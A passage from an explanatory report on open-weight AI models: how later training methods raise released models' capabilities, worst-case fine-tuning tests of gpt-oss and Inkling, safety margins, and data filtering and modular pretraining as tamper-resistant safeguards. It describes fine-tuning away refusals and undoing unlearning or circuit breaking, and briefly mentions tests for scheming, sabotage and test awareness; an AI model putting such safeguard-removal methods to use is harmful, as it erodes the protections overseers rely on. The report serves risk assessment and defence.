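The scores for the original come from NVIDIA's report and those for Hermes 4 from its developers, so small differences mean little. Hermes 4 is the better test of how much old weights can improve because Nous Research did not change the model's design. On AIME 2024, the gain to 81.9% is best measured from the original Llama's 20.0%. Measuring it from the 11.4% that Hermes 4's developers report with reasoning switched off would exaggerate the gain.

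On Epoch AI's trend, the rise on GPQA Diamond from 43.4% to 70.6% would correspond to about 180 times the training compute. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the trend describes the effect of more pretraining, and nobody had pretrained a model with 180 times as much compute as this one. A safer conclusion is that the new method gave Llama abilities in mathematics and science that its scores at release barely showed.

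The choice of training recipe mattered a great deal. Cogito 405B, another company's reasoning model built on the same Llama weights, scored 40.8% on AIME 2024 when Teknium and colleagues tested it, about half of Hermes 4's score. Somebody who had tried only Cogito's recipe would have underestimated how capable the Llama weights could become.

The improvement was also uneven, as retraining made the model much better at solving problems but hardly changed what it knew. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, Hermes 4 scored 25.8% with reasoning and 22.1% without. On MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of academic subjects, it scored 87.2%, slightly below the 88.6% that NVIDIA gives for the original. The danger of misuse may therefore grow faster where the obstacle is planning or debugging than where it is some obscure piece of knowledge, unless the model can look that up.

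These results confirm Nesov's main claim, that a later method could turn the old weights into a strong reasoning model. They don't confirm his cost estimate, because Nous Research used 5,000 times as many examples as the s1 team. DeepSeek had already released an updated R1 that scored 86.5% on AIME 2024, so Hermes 4 didn't give the public a new level of mathematical ability.

Llama 3.1 405B had a lot of room to improve because Meta had not trained it to reason at length. A model that has already had such training may have less. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI tried to make its open model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, the model's hacking ability improved only slightly. The paper suggests that the model's extensive earlier training was part of the reason. This result does not establish how much gpt-oss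 would gain from a new training method, as reasoning training was in 2024.

### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

Some researchers think that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, largely fixes what the model can ever do. On this view, later methods mostly bring out abilities the model already has. *Continually self-improving AI* interprets s1 as evidence that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. A thousand worked solutions do seem too few to teach a model much mathematics it didn't already know.

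*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers more systematic evidence from mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. It reports the pass@k pattern that Nesov discussed, in which reinforcement learning helps when models get a few attempts at each problem but hurts when they get many. It also found that the original models already produced the trained models' lines of reasoning some of the time. If these findings hold, reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds, and may even remove a few.

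However, tests that allow many attempts can overstate the original model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. These authors partly addressed this problem by examining the reasoning as well as the answers.

Another argument for the ceiling was based on the weights themselves. Researchers had found that training after pretraining hardly changes a statistic called effective rank, which describes how evenly a table of weights spreads its effects over different directions. They took this as a sign that such training is superficial. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) undermines that inference. The paper describes adding random changes to a small Qwen model, equal in overall size to the changes real training had made. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 59.5%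 to about 5%, yet its effective rank changed by only half a percent. A small change in effective rank therefore doesn't show whether training has done anything important.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something new. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). After training, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and with arrangements of steps they had never seen. They had learned to reuse parts of old solutions in new combinations, although some arrangements remained difficult.

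How much a model can improve after release may depend on the skills it already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning builds new kinds of reasoning only when a model already has the component skills, and otherwise amplifies its existing abilities. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks likewise helped only modestly when the test required an unfamiliar skill. On this account, a model can gain abilities beyond those it shows at release, but its existing skills limit how far it can go.

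It is harder to argue that distillation is limited by what the released model could already do. Even *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* concludes that a teacher can pass on reasoning patterns that the student did not have. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that the name of a method doesn't determine whether it creates capabilities or only elicits them. Good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only reinforce existing behaviour. With enough data, fine-tuning can even replace some pretraining. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that it gave appreciable results on models with no pretraining. By then, though, the user is paying to train something close to a new model,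 and the published weights contribute less.

An experiment could separate the two views. Researchers would choose problems with answers that are easy to check but almost impossible to guess, such as long computer programs, and have the original model attempt each one thousands of times. If it fails a problem 10,000 times in a row, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of success on each attempt is below 0.03% (3 divided by the number of attempts). The researchers would then apply the new method, without training on those problems or close relatives of them, and count how many the model now solves. If nearly all its new successes are on problems the original solved occasionally, the method mostly revealed an existing ability. If it regularly solves problems that the original failed 10,000 times, the method added something, at least for any practical purpose. Anyone with enough hardware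 could run this experiment on the July 2024 weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which are still available.

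## Can testing before release find the worst a model could become?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model has to rely only on the methods it already has to estimate how capable the model could become.

Tests of a model as shipped are a poor guide to the worst it could become. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% on written questions about creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained a copy further, the copy scored above 20%, the company's rough estimate for human experts. Some of that rise came from new skill, and some came from knowledge that the refusals had hidden.

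A closed developer can test its product with the refusals and filters in place, since customers can only try to trick their way past them. For open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends judging the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights. Two Chinese organisations, the safety group Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, wrote the framework.

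In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer tries to make the most dangerous version of a model before anyone else does. The developer trains away the model's refusals, trains it further in a dangerous subject, gives it useful tools, and then tests the result. If even this version falls short of the capability threshold, the developer has some reason to expect that other people's versions will too.

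### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues ran the best-documented test of this kind before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They focused on biology and hacking. OpenAI also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues left this out because gpt-oss was far from OpenAI's threshold for it and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

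The researchers began with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing the model's general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning and to answer specialist questions, with extra practice in its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command-line terminal, standard security tools and a web browser that blocked sites with posted solutions.

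In hacking, they also had the model imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and they added scaffolding that made it propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method gained more than four percentage points. In biology, taking a majority vote among many answers didn't help.

They mainly compared against o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold. A model is High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The results below come from the study and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A "strong expert" is one who scored at the 80th percentile of the experts OpenAI tested.

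| Test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% for experts | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two, about level with o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the expert and o3 |
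| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the expert and o3 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Simulated attacks on small networks | Not measured | 0%, the same as o3 |

On the multiple-choice test, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 in the study but lower than o3 in the model card. The two results come from slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a gap that small could be chance. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped run four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 on average.

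Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of them in biology, though often by a small margin. Without fine-tuning or web search, gpt-oss did no better on most of the tests than at least one model that was already public. Nobody had fine-tuned the other three in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk, and published the weights.

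The hacking scores hardly changed because the original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and because it made little use of the browser. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or dropping promising approaches too soon. These weaknesses affect long tasks of any kind, so a later advance in AI agents could make the model a better hacker even if the advance wasn't intended for hacking.

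The study lists several reasons why the researchers may not have reached the limit of what the model could do. Their training data was small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolding was simple, although other researchers had done better with a lead agent that delegates work to other agents. They hadn't tried further pretraining, which might have restored the knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. OpenAI describes the capture-the-flag results as probable lower bounds.

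### How much outsiders could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR published an account of its part in October 2025. It had read an early draft with results from a different model, o4-mini, a description of the training data, and records of some tests. OpenAI wanted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR didn't assess the overall capabilities of gpt-oss or say whether OpenAI should release it. The review took place under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR removed one reference to the early draft at OpenAI's request, but says this didn't change its conclusions.

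METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. Some clearly improved the study. In response to them, OpenAI added the extra practice at finding laboratory mistakes and reran a test whose earlier version had overestimated performance. METR also asked for graphs in both domains showing how scores rise with more computing per answer, but OpenAI supplied them for only one evaluation. According to the model card, OpenAI declined a reviewer's request to use its best-of-several scaffolding on every test because it expected little further gain.

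METR's main remaining criticism is that OpenAI hasn't published which test results would lead it to classify a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them.

METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time. The exception was the test on published laboratory procedures. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 therefore doesn't show that gpt-oss was far below the threshold. If the two were about equally capable in biology, gpt-oss was probably close to it as well, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close.

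METR also pointed out a case that its review did not cover. A biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain the model for its own research and publish the new weights. Someone else could then start from those weights.

### The Inkling tests

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has since provided a second example. It released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July.

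Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, outside tests and a fine-tuning study. Four outside organisations had early access. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Scale AI covered general misuse, and Handshake AI covered conversations with vulnerable users. The company reports that they found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open models allow. It also reports that, where they examined safeguards, they didn't find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

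In the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests. These copies remained comparable to other open models on the weapons and hacking tests.

This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals, but it doesn't mention training the copies in biology or hacking, which OpenAI did. That omission matters because Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service and offers Inkling as a model for customers to adapt. If customers can train it to be better at their work, an attacker can presumably train it to be better at biology or hacking. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also gives no scores for the dangerous-capability tests, and Willison found it much shorter than he expects from an American AI company.

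The company's conclusion is also about marginal risk: it found that Inkling was unlikely to add much danger to what people could already download. This doesn't establish how dangerous those other models are. The same argument will be harder to make for a stronger model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that more powerful successors were already in training, and Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

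### What more testing can fix

A test can understate a model's danger because the testers made too little effort or tested the wrong domain, or because the method that would have revealed a dangerous ability did not exist yet.

More testing helps when testers have put in too little effort, including in choosing a good training recipe. Llama weights trained with Nous Research's recipe scored about twice as high on a mathematics contest as those trained with Cogito's. But nobody can try everything. Casper and colleagues point out that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights). People can also merge models, remove parts of them or distil them.

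One useful check is whether the score is still rising when the testers stop. In the hacking study, Wallace and colleagues estimated what more attempts would achieve. The simple formula for pass@k assumes that attempts are independent, but a model often fails in the same way each time. They therefore used

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and a value of α below 1 means that repeated attempts help less. With p = 5% and 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99%. If α is 0.5, it is only 40%. Their fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges. The reported scores allowed 12. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws could make hundreds of attempts unnoticed, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection.

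How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers should specify the attacker before testing. The taxonomy, posted in August 2026, describes an attacker by technical skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Its examples include a lone microbiology researcher with a shared university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000, and a criminal group of five with up to $1 million and at most a week. The researcher already has the biological knowledge, so the tests should look at how much the model helps with planning. The criminals need the model to supply knowledge about their targets.

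Zhang also recommends matching the test methods to the attacker. Testers can use clever prompts to imitate someone who only has a chat window, but an expert would fine-tune the model. A low-budget test will understate what a rich attacker could do. In a survey of 12 companies' safety policies, Zhang found that many describe attackers only with phrases such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, had mostly published no such descriptions.

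For open models, though, a profile of the typical attacker can be misleading. Tse and colleagues note that one expert team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to run. A lone researcher may then have a model that cost a million dollars to prepare. A developer should therefore test with the skill and resources of the most capable group that might share its work.

Choosing the wrong domain to test is harder to correct, because extra tests help only if somebody thinks of the right one. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and hacking, while the Inkling tests also covered loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. If they are wrong, a developer could follow their list and still miss the danger. Even within the right domain, tests can miss what matters. Most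 of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless questions meant to stand in for difficult steps in making a weapon, and they are informative only if those steps are the ones that stop people from making one.

Testing before release cannot include methods that nobody has invented yet. Meta could have spent months fine-tuning Llama 3.1 in 2024 without finding the reasoning training that DeepSeek published the following January. A company with better methods than the public can test somewhat more. OpenAI used its own unpublished training software on gpt-oss, so it may have tested some methods that outsiders would discover later. That advantage lasts only until outsiders catch up, and most open-weight developers don't have it.

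Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small 15 days after Inkling, which has more than three times as many weights. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that the smaller model scored 89.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond, against 87.2% for Inkling. If better training explains the difference, the same training might also improve Inkling, whose weights were already public.

Waiting reduces this error. Thinking Machines suggests releasing models in stages, letting customers fine-tune a model on the company's machines before anyone can download it. If customers discover a dangerous use, the company can still withdraw access. A year of this would cover the new methods developed that year, and might cover the largest gains if gains on old weights shrink over time. But the weights would then be public, and people could use any later methods on them.

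Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." For open models, this is mainly because the system someone eventually runs may not yet exist at the time of testing.

### How large a safety margin?

Since the tests leave out later methods, a developer has to leave room for them. Suppose the threshold on some test is T and scores rise by s points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Let G be the total compute-equivalent gain from later methods, meaning the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match them. If e is an allowance for errors in the test itself, then

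highest acceptable score = T − s × log₁₀ G − e.

Take an invented threshold of 80, and borrow the 12 points per tenfold increase that Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond. If later methods may add as much as ten times the training compute, the fine-tuned model must score no more than 68. If the test could also be wrong by 4 points, the limit falls to 64. Without that allowance, other assumptions give these limits:

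| Gain from later methods (G) | Safety margin | Highest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 points | 74 |
| 10 times | 12 points | 68 |
| 100 times | 24 points | 56 |
| 180 times | 27 points | 53 |

The last row is roughly what happened to Llama 3.1 405B, whose score on GPQA Diamond rose from 43.4% to 70.6%. A tenfold margin added to its original score would have allowed for only 55.4%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the margin should be added to the score after worst-case fine-tuning, and nobody has published such a score from 2024 for Llama. That score would have had to be at least 58.6% for a tenfold margin to be enough.

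G is a forecast, so the margin is not a measurement. On release day, nobody can measure the effect of research that hasn't happened. The gains Davidson and colleagues found for older techniques are only a rough guide. Someone who chooses 10 is betting that all later methods together will do much less for the new model than reasoning training did for Llama. That may be a good bet for a model like gpt-oss, which has already had extensive reasoning training.

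The forecast also has to include how long the margin must last. If later methods have the same effect as tripling the training compute each year, a tenfold margin lasts about two years and one month. If they have the same effect as increasing it by 50% a year, the margin lasts nearly six years. The published copies may well remain available for longer than either period.

Some tests can't measure a margin. Every model in OpenAI's study scored 0% on the simulated network attacks without hints, so a model close to its first success would have had the same score as one with no chance of succeeding. Inkling already scores 87.2% on GPQA Diamond, so that test can measure less than 13 points of further improvement. Developers need tests with tasks that current models sometimes complete and much better models would still sometimes fail.

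Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones, but they don't say how much lower. They prefer an overall judgement of the likely attackers, the ways people will use the model, and how well society could cope with the harm. They also advise developers to report wider uncertainty for open models, and to retest whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes.

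Their framework sorts models into three zones. Under it, developers can release the full weights of a green model, but only if the risk from maliciously modified versions is also acceptable. They restrict or stage access to a yellow model, and they don't release a red one. If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are public, the only remaining options are measures taken by the rest of society.

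The developer usually chooses the margin and may badly want to publish the model. Outsiders can't easily judge that choice if they don't know the threshold. METR suggests that companies should regularly show their thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins. A developer could state its assumed value of G at the same time. In the example above, assuming a G of 3 rather than 100 changes whether a model that scores 70 is fit to release.

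## Can safeguards be built into weights that anyone may alter?

Since no test can cover methods that nobody has invented, a developer might prefer to build a safeguard into the weights, so that every copy carries it. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo such a safeguard by altering the weights. If developers could make it high enough, the second premise of the argument would weaken, because people could no longer easily bring out a dangerous ability after release.

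Safeguards outside the weights of an open model have almost no tamper resistance. A closed developer can run a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. An open developer can publish a similar filter with the model, which may prevent accidents or stop unskilled users. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that anyone who runs the model can easily switch the filter off.

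### Why trained refusals don't last

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining. Developers then train it to refuse dangerous requests, using far fewer examples. This later training changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier paper that compares fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper, as it did in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, and the abilities underneath come back quickly.

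Users can also weaken a safeguard without meaning to. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon disabled one of the most tamper-resistant safeguards then available. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge notes might do the same. People who want a model without refusals don't have to train one themselves. Casper and colleagues report that others have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

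Researchers have tried to make built-in safeguards harder to remove. In circuit breaking, they train a model so that a forbidden subject scrambles its internal processing. In unlearning, they try to erase the subject from a finished model. According to the UK AI Security Institute, someone can undo current methods in a few minutes with a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can defeat any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make this laborious. It therefore makes sense to judge a safeguard by how much work it adds for an attacker.

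### Leaving the knowledge out

Knowledge that a model never learned is harder to add later. O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some learned from ordinary data, and others from data without text related to biological threats.

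The researchers built a filter with two stages. They had an AI model draw up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, a small model trained to tell threat-related biology from harmless text, which decided what to remove. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so it used less than 1% as much computing as the training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

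This also removed a lot of harmless biology, but the researchers found no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. The tests covered high-school and college biology, 53 other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

The standard test for the missing knowledge has four options per question, and anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

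They then trained the models further on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The two approaches have different weaknesses:

| What the researchers did to the model | Circuit breaking alone | Filtering alone |
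|---|---|---|
| Trained it further on threat-related biology | Failed early | Resisted up to 10,000 steps |
| Trained it further on unrelated text | Failed quickly | No change |
| Gave it a passage containing the answer | Resisted | Failed |
| Combined further training with the passage | Failed | Failed |

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". The longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $68 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. An attack ten times as long would cost about $680 and would not be much harder for anyone able to set up the first.

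Good training data may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers used an existing collection of harmless documents that stand in for dangerous ones, and its makers reported spending over $200,000 on the collection and its accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that attackers might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble their own data, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to get. If so, filtering mainly protects against people who lack expertise. Its protection also depends on the data staying scarce. Distillation from a stronger model might supply some of that data, but nobody knows how much that would reduce the cost in biology.

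### When someone supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this until the researchers trained the model further.

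The researchers add that a model with a search tool may not help an attacker much in such cases, because the attacker could use the same tool and read the same page. This argument is persuasive when one page holds the answer, but less so when the attacker has to find 50 papers, notice which ones contradict each other and work out a procedure from the rest. That work takes skill, and a good model could do much of it.

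Later methods may make this weakness worse. Reasoning training would probably affect a filtered model as it did Llama 3.1 405B. The model would still lack the filtered facts, but it would be much better at using them if somebody supplied them. Filtering therefore protects better against capability gains that depend on what a model remembers than against gains in how well it reasons about what it reads.

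O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false biology, in the hope that wrong beliefs would be even harder to correct than ignorance. This training had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them guess.

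All these experiments used small models that couldn't hold a conversation and were less capable than other open models of their size. The result may not carry over to large models. Casper and colleagues interpret the worst-case study of gpt-oss as showing that OpenAI's filtering of the training data was ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

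### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI applied a similar idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open models so far. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The weights are on Hugging Face, where the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion of them, about 400 times as many as in the *Deep Ignorance* models.

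Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company attributes some of the improvement to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and some to security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It says it doesn't want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability.

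Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model received a program's source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model supplied, with the usual protections switched on. It had three attempts at each task. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the same scores and adds that the released model still outperformed its predecessor.

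The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but more attempts might make up the difference. If attempts were independent, the released model would need between four and five to match what the unfiltered version did in three. With Wallace and colleagues' correction for repeated failures, and an α of 0.5, it would need six. Some tasks may be beyond the released model however often it tries, and Moonshot hasn't published the scores for larger numbers of attempts that would settle this. But for anyone who can afford to run the model twice as long, the safeguard may add little more than the cost of the extra electricity.

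No one appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability. Moonshot compared the model with and without the data, which measures the removal's effect at release but not its resistance to tampering. There is some reason to expect less resistance than in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data. Maier describes a removal from only the later stages of training, and a model already trained on security material in pretraining would have less to relearn. Data on hacking is also probably much easier to find than data on biological weapons, because programmers routinely publish flaws and repairs for defenders to use.

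The hardest published test of a data filter so far used models far too weak to be dangerous. Moonshot's Kimi model has strong hacking skills, but no one has published a test of this kind on it. A useful next step would be to give the released and unfiltered versions of Kimi the same further training and see how quickly the gap between them closes. Outsiders can't do this because Moonshot hasn't released the unfiltered version.

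### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A company that filters virology out of its training data can't sell the same model to vaccine researchers, and training a second model for them is very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this, which they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and they developed the method with researchers at Anthropic.

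A language model processes text through a stack of layers. GRAM adds several small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject, alongside the large core that handles everything else. The output of a layer is

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

Labels on the training data determine which parts of the model learn from it. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is on and always learns, but the core learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on ordinary text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is occasionally switched on too, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Most of the virology knowledge should therefore end up in the virology module. A developer can delete that module before publishing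 the weights and keep the complete model on its own machines for customers it has vetted.

Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. One training run gave them any combination of the four subjects, whereas filtering would have taken a separate run for each combination.

They measured what a model had learned by comparing it with an ordinary model of the same kind:

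compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to do equally well ÷ all its training.

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. In a small trial on children's stories, models kept a ratio of 0.95 on the topics the researchers left in, almost the same as with filtering. When the researchers removed stories about deadlines, the ratio on that topic fell to 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering. Small models have fairly high ratios even on removed topics because much of what they learn from any text is how language works. The ratio on removed topics fell as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, which is encouraging for larger models.

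GRAM is also less affected by labelling mistakes than ordinary filtering is. When half the training data had no labels, ordinary filtering let most of the unwanted knowledge through, with a ratio of 0.85 on removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. This could matter a great deal in practice, because no filter for internet-sized data will label everything correctly.

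The evidence on tamper resistance is thinner. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens of text, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning, but the researchers expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They also don't know how the method interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic mentioned modular training in July 2026 as possibly promising for open weights but hasn't used it in its products, and Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

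GRAM could also create something new to steal. In the main experiment, each module had about 49 million weights, in a model with 800 million. If a company published the core and kept the modules, a thief would need only a small file to restore the missing subject in every public copy. Plain filtering creates no such file, unless the company has also trained an unfiltered model.

### Abilities that nobody can leave out

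Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer and sort them into five groups: choosing the training data, training for tamper resistance, testing altered models, releasing in stages, and tracing models after release. One of the problems with training data is that filtering works much better against some dangers than others.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, which a developer can find and remove. Tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with harmful requests don't depend on any particular fact. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. If this explanation is right, filtering offers little protection against loss of control, because a misaligned model's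 aims are tendencies too.

General abilities, such as planning, are even harder to leave out. A model can learn to plan from construction schedules, chess commentary, detective stories and mathematical proofs, and then improve through reinforcement learning on any task with many steps. Removing all of this data and training would leave a model that hardly anyone would want.

AI research is a less extreme case. A developer could leave machine-learning papers and their code out of the training data. This might slow a model down on specialised tasks, but it could still program, use statistics and check results, and it could read the papers when it needed them. The developer would also lose customers, because many paying users of AI models are programmers who build AI products. Moonshot faced a milder version of this choice. It kept the general programming data because the model needed it, and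 the model could still do four-fifths of the hacking tasks. Roland and colleagues accept that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

A capable model might also work out what its developer removed from the training data. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from information scattered across their training data, and they list as an open problem whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that has passed a filter. This seems a bigger worry for software than for biology. A model can run a program, see it fail and try again thousands of times, so it can discover much of what is in a security manual. But it can't learn how a particular virus behaves by reasoning alone, because somebody has to do the experiment.

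These differences affect the safety margin a developer needs. In biology, careful filtering throughout training could justify assuming smaller gains from later methods, if the developer has also tested the model with a search tool and with further training. In hacking, the one published comparison supports only a small reduction in the margin. In planning and AI research, developers have found nothing they can reasonably leave out of training, so they still need the full margin.

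## Does the least cautious developer decide for everyone?

A developer can choose a wide safety margin for its own models, but not for anyone else's. If several companies can train models of about the same ability, the public gets that ability as soon as one of them decides that publishing is safe.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when any member of a group can start a project that affects everybody, harmful projects go ahead too often, even if everyone means well. In one hypothetical example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead. In a real example, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little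 harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

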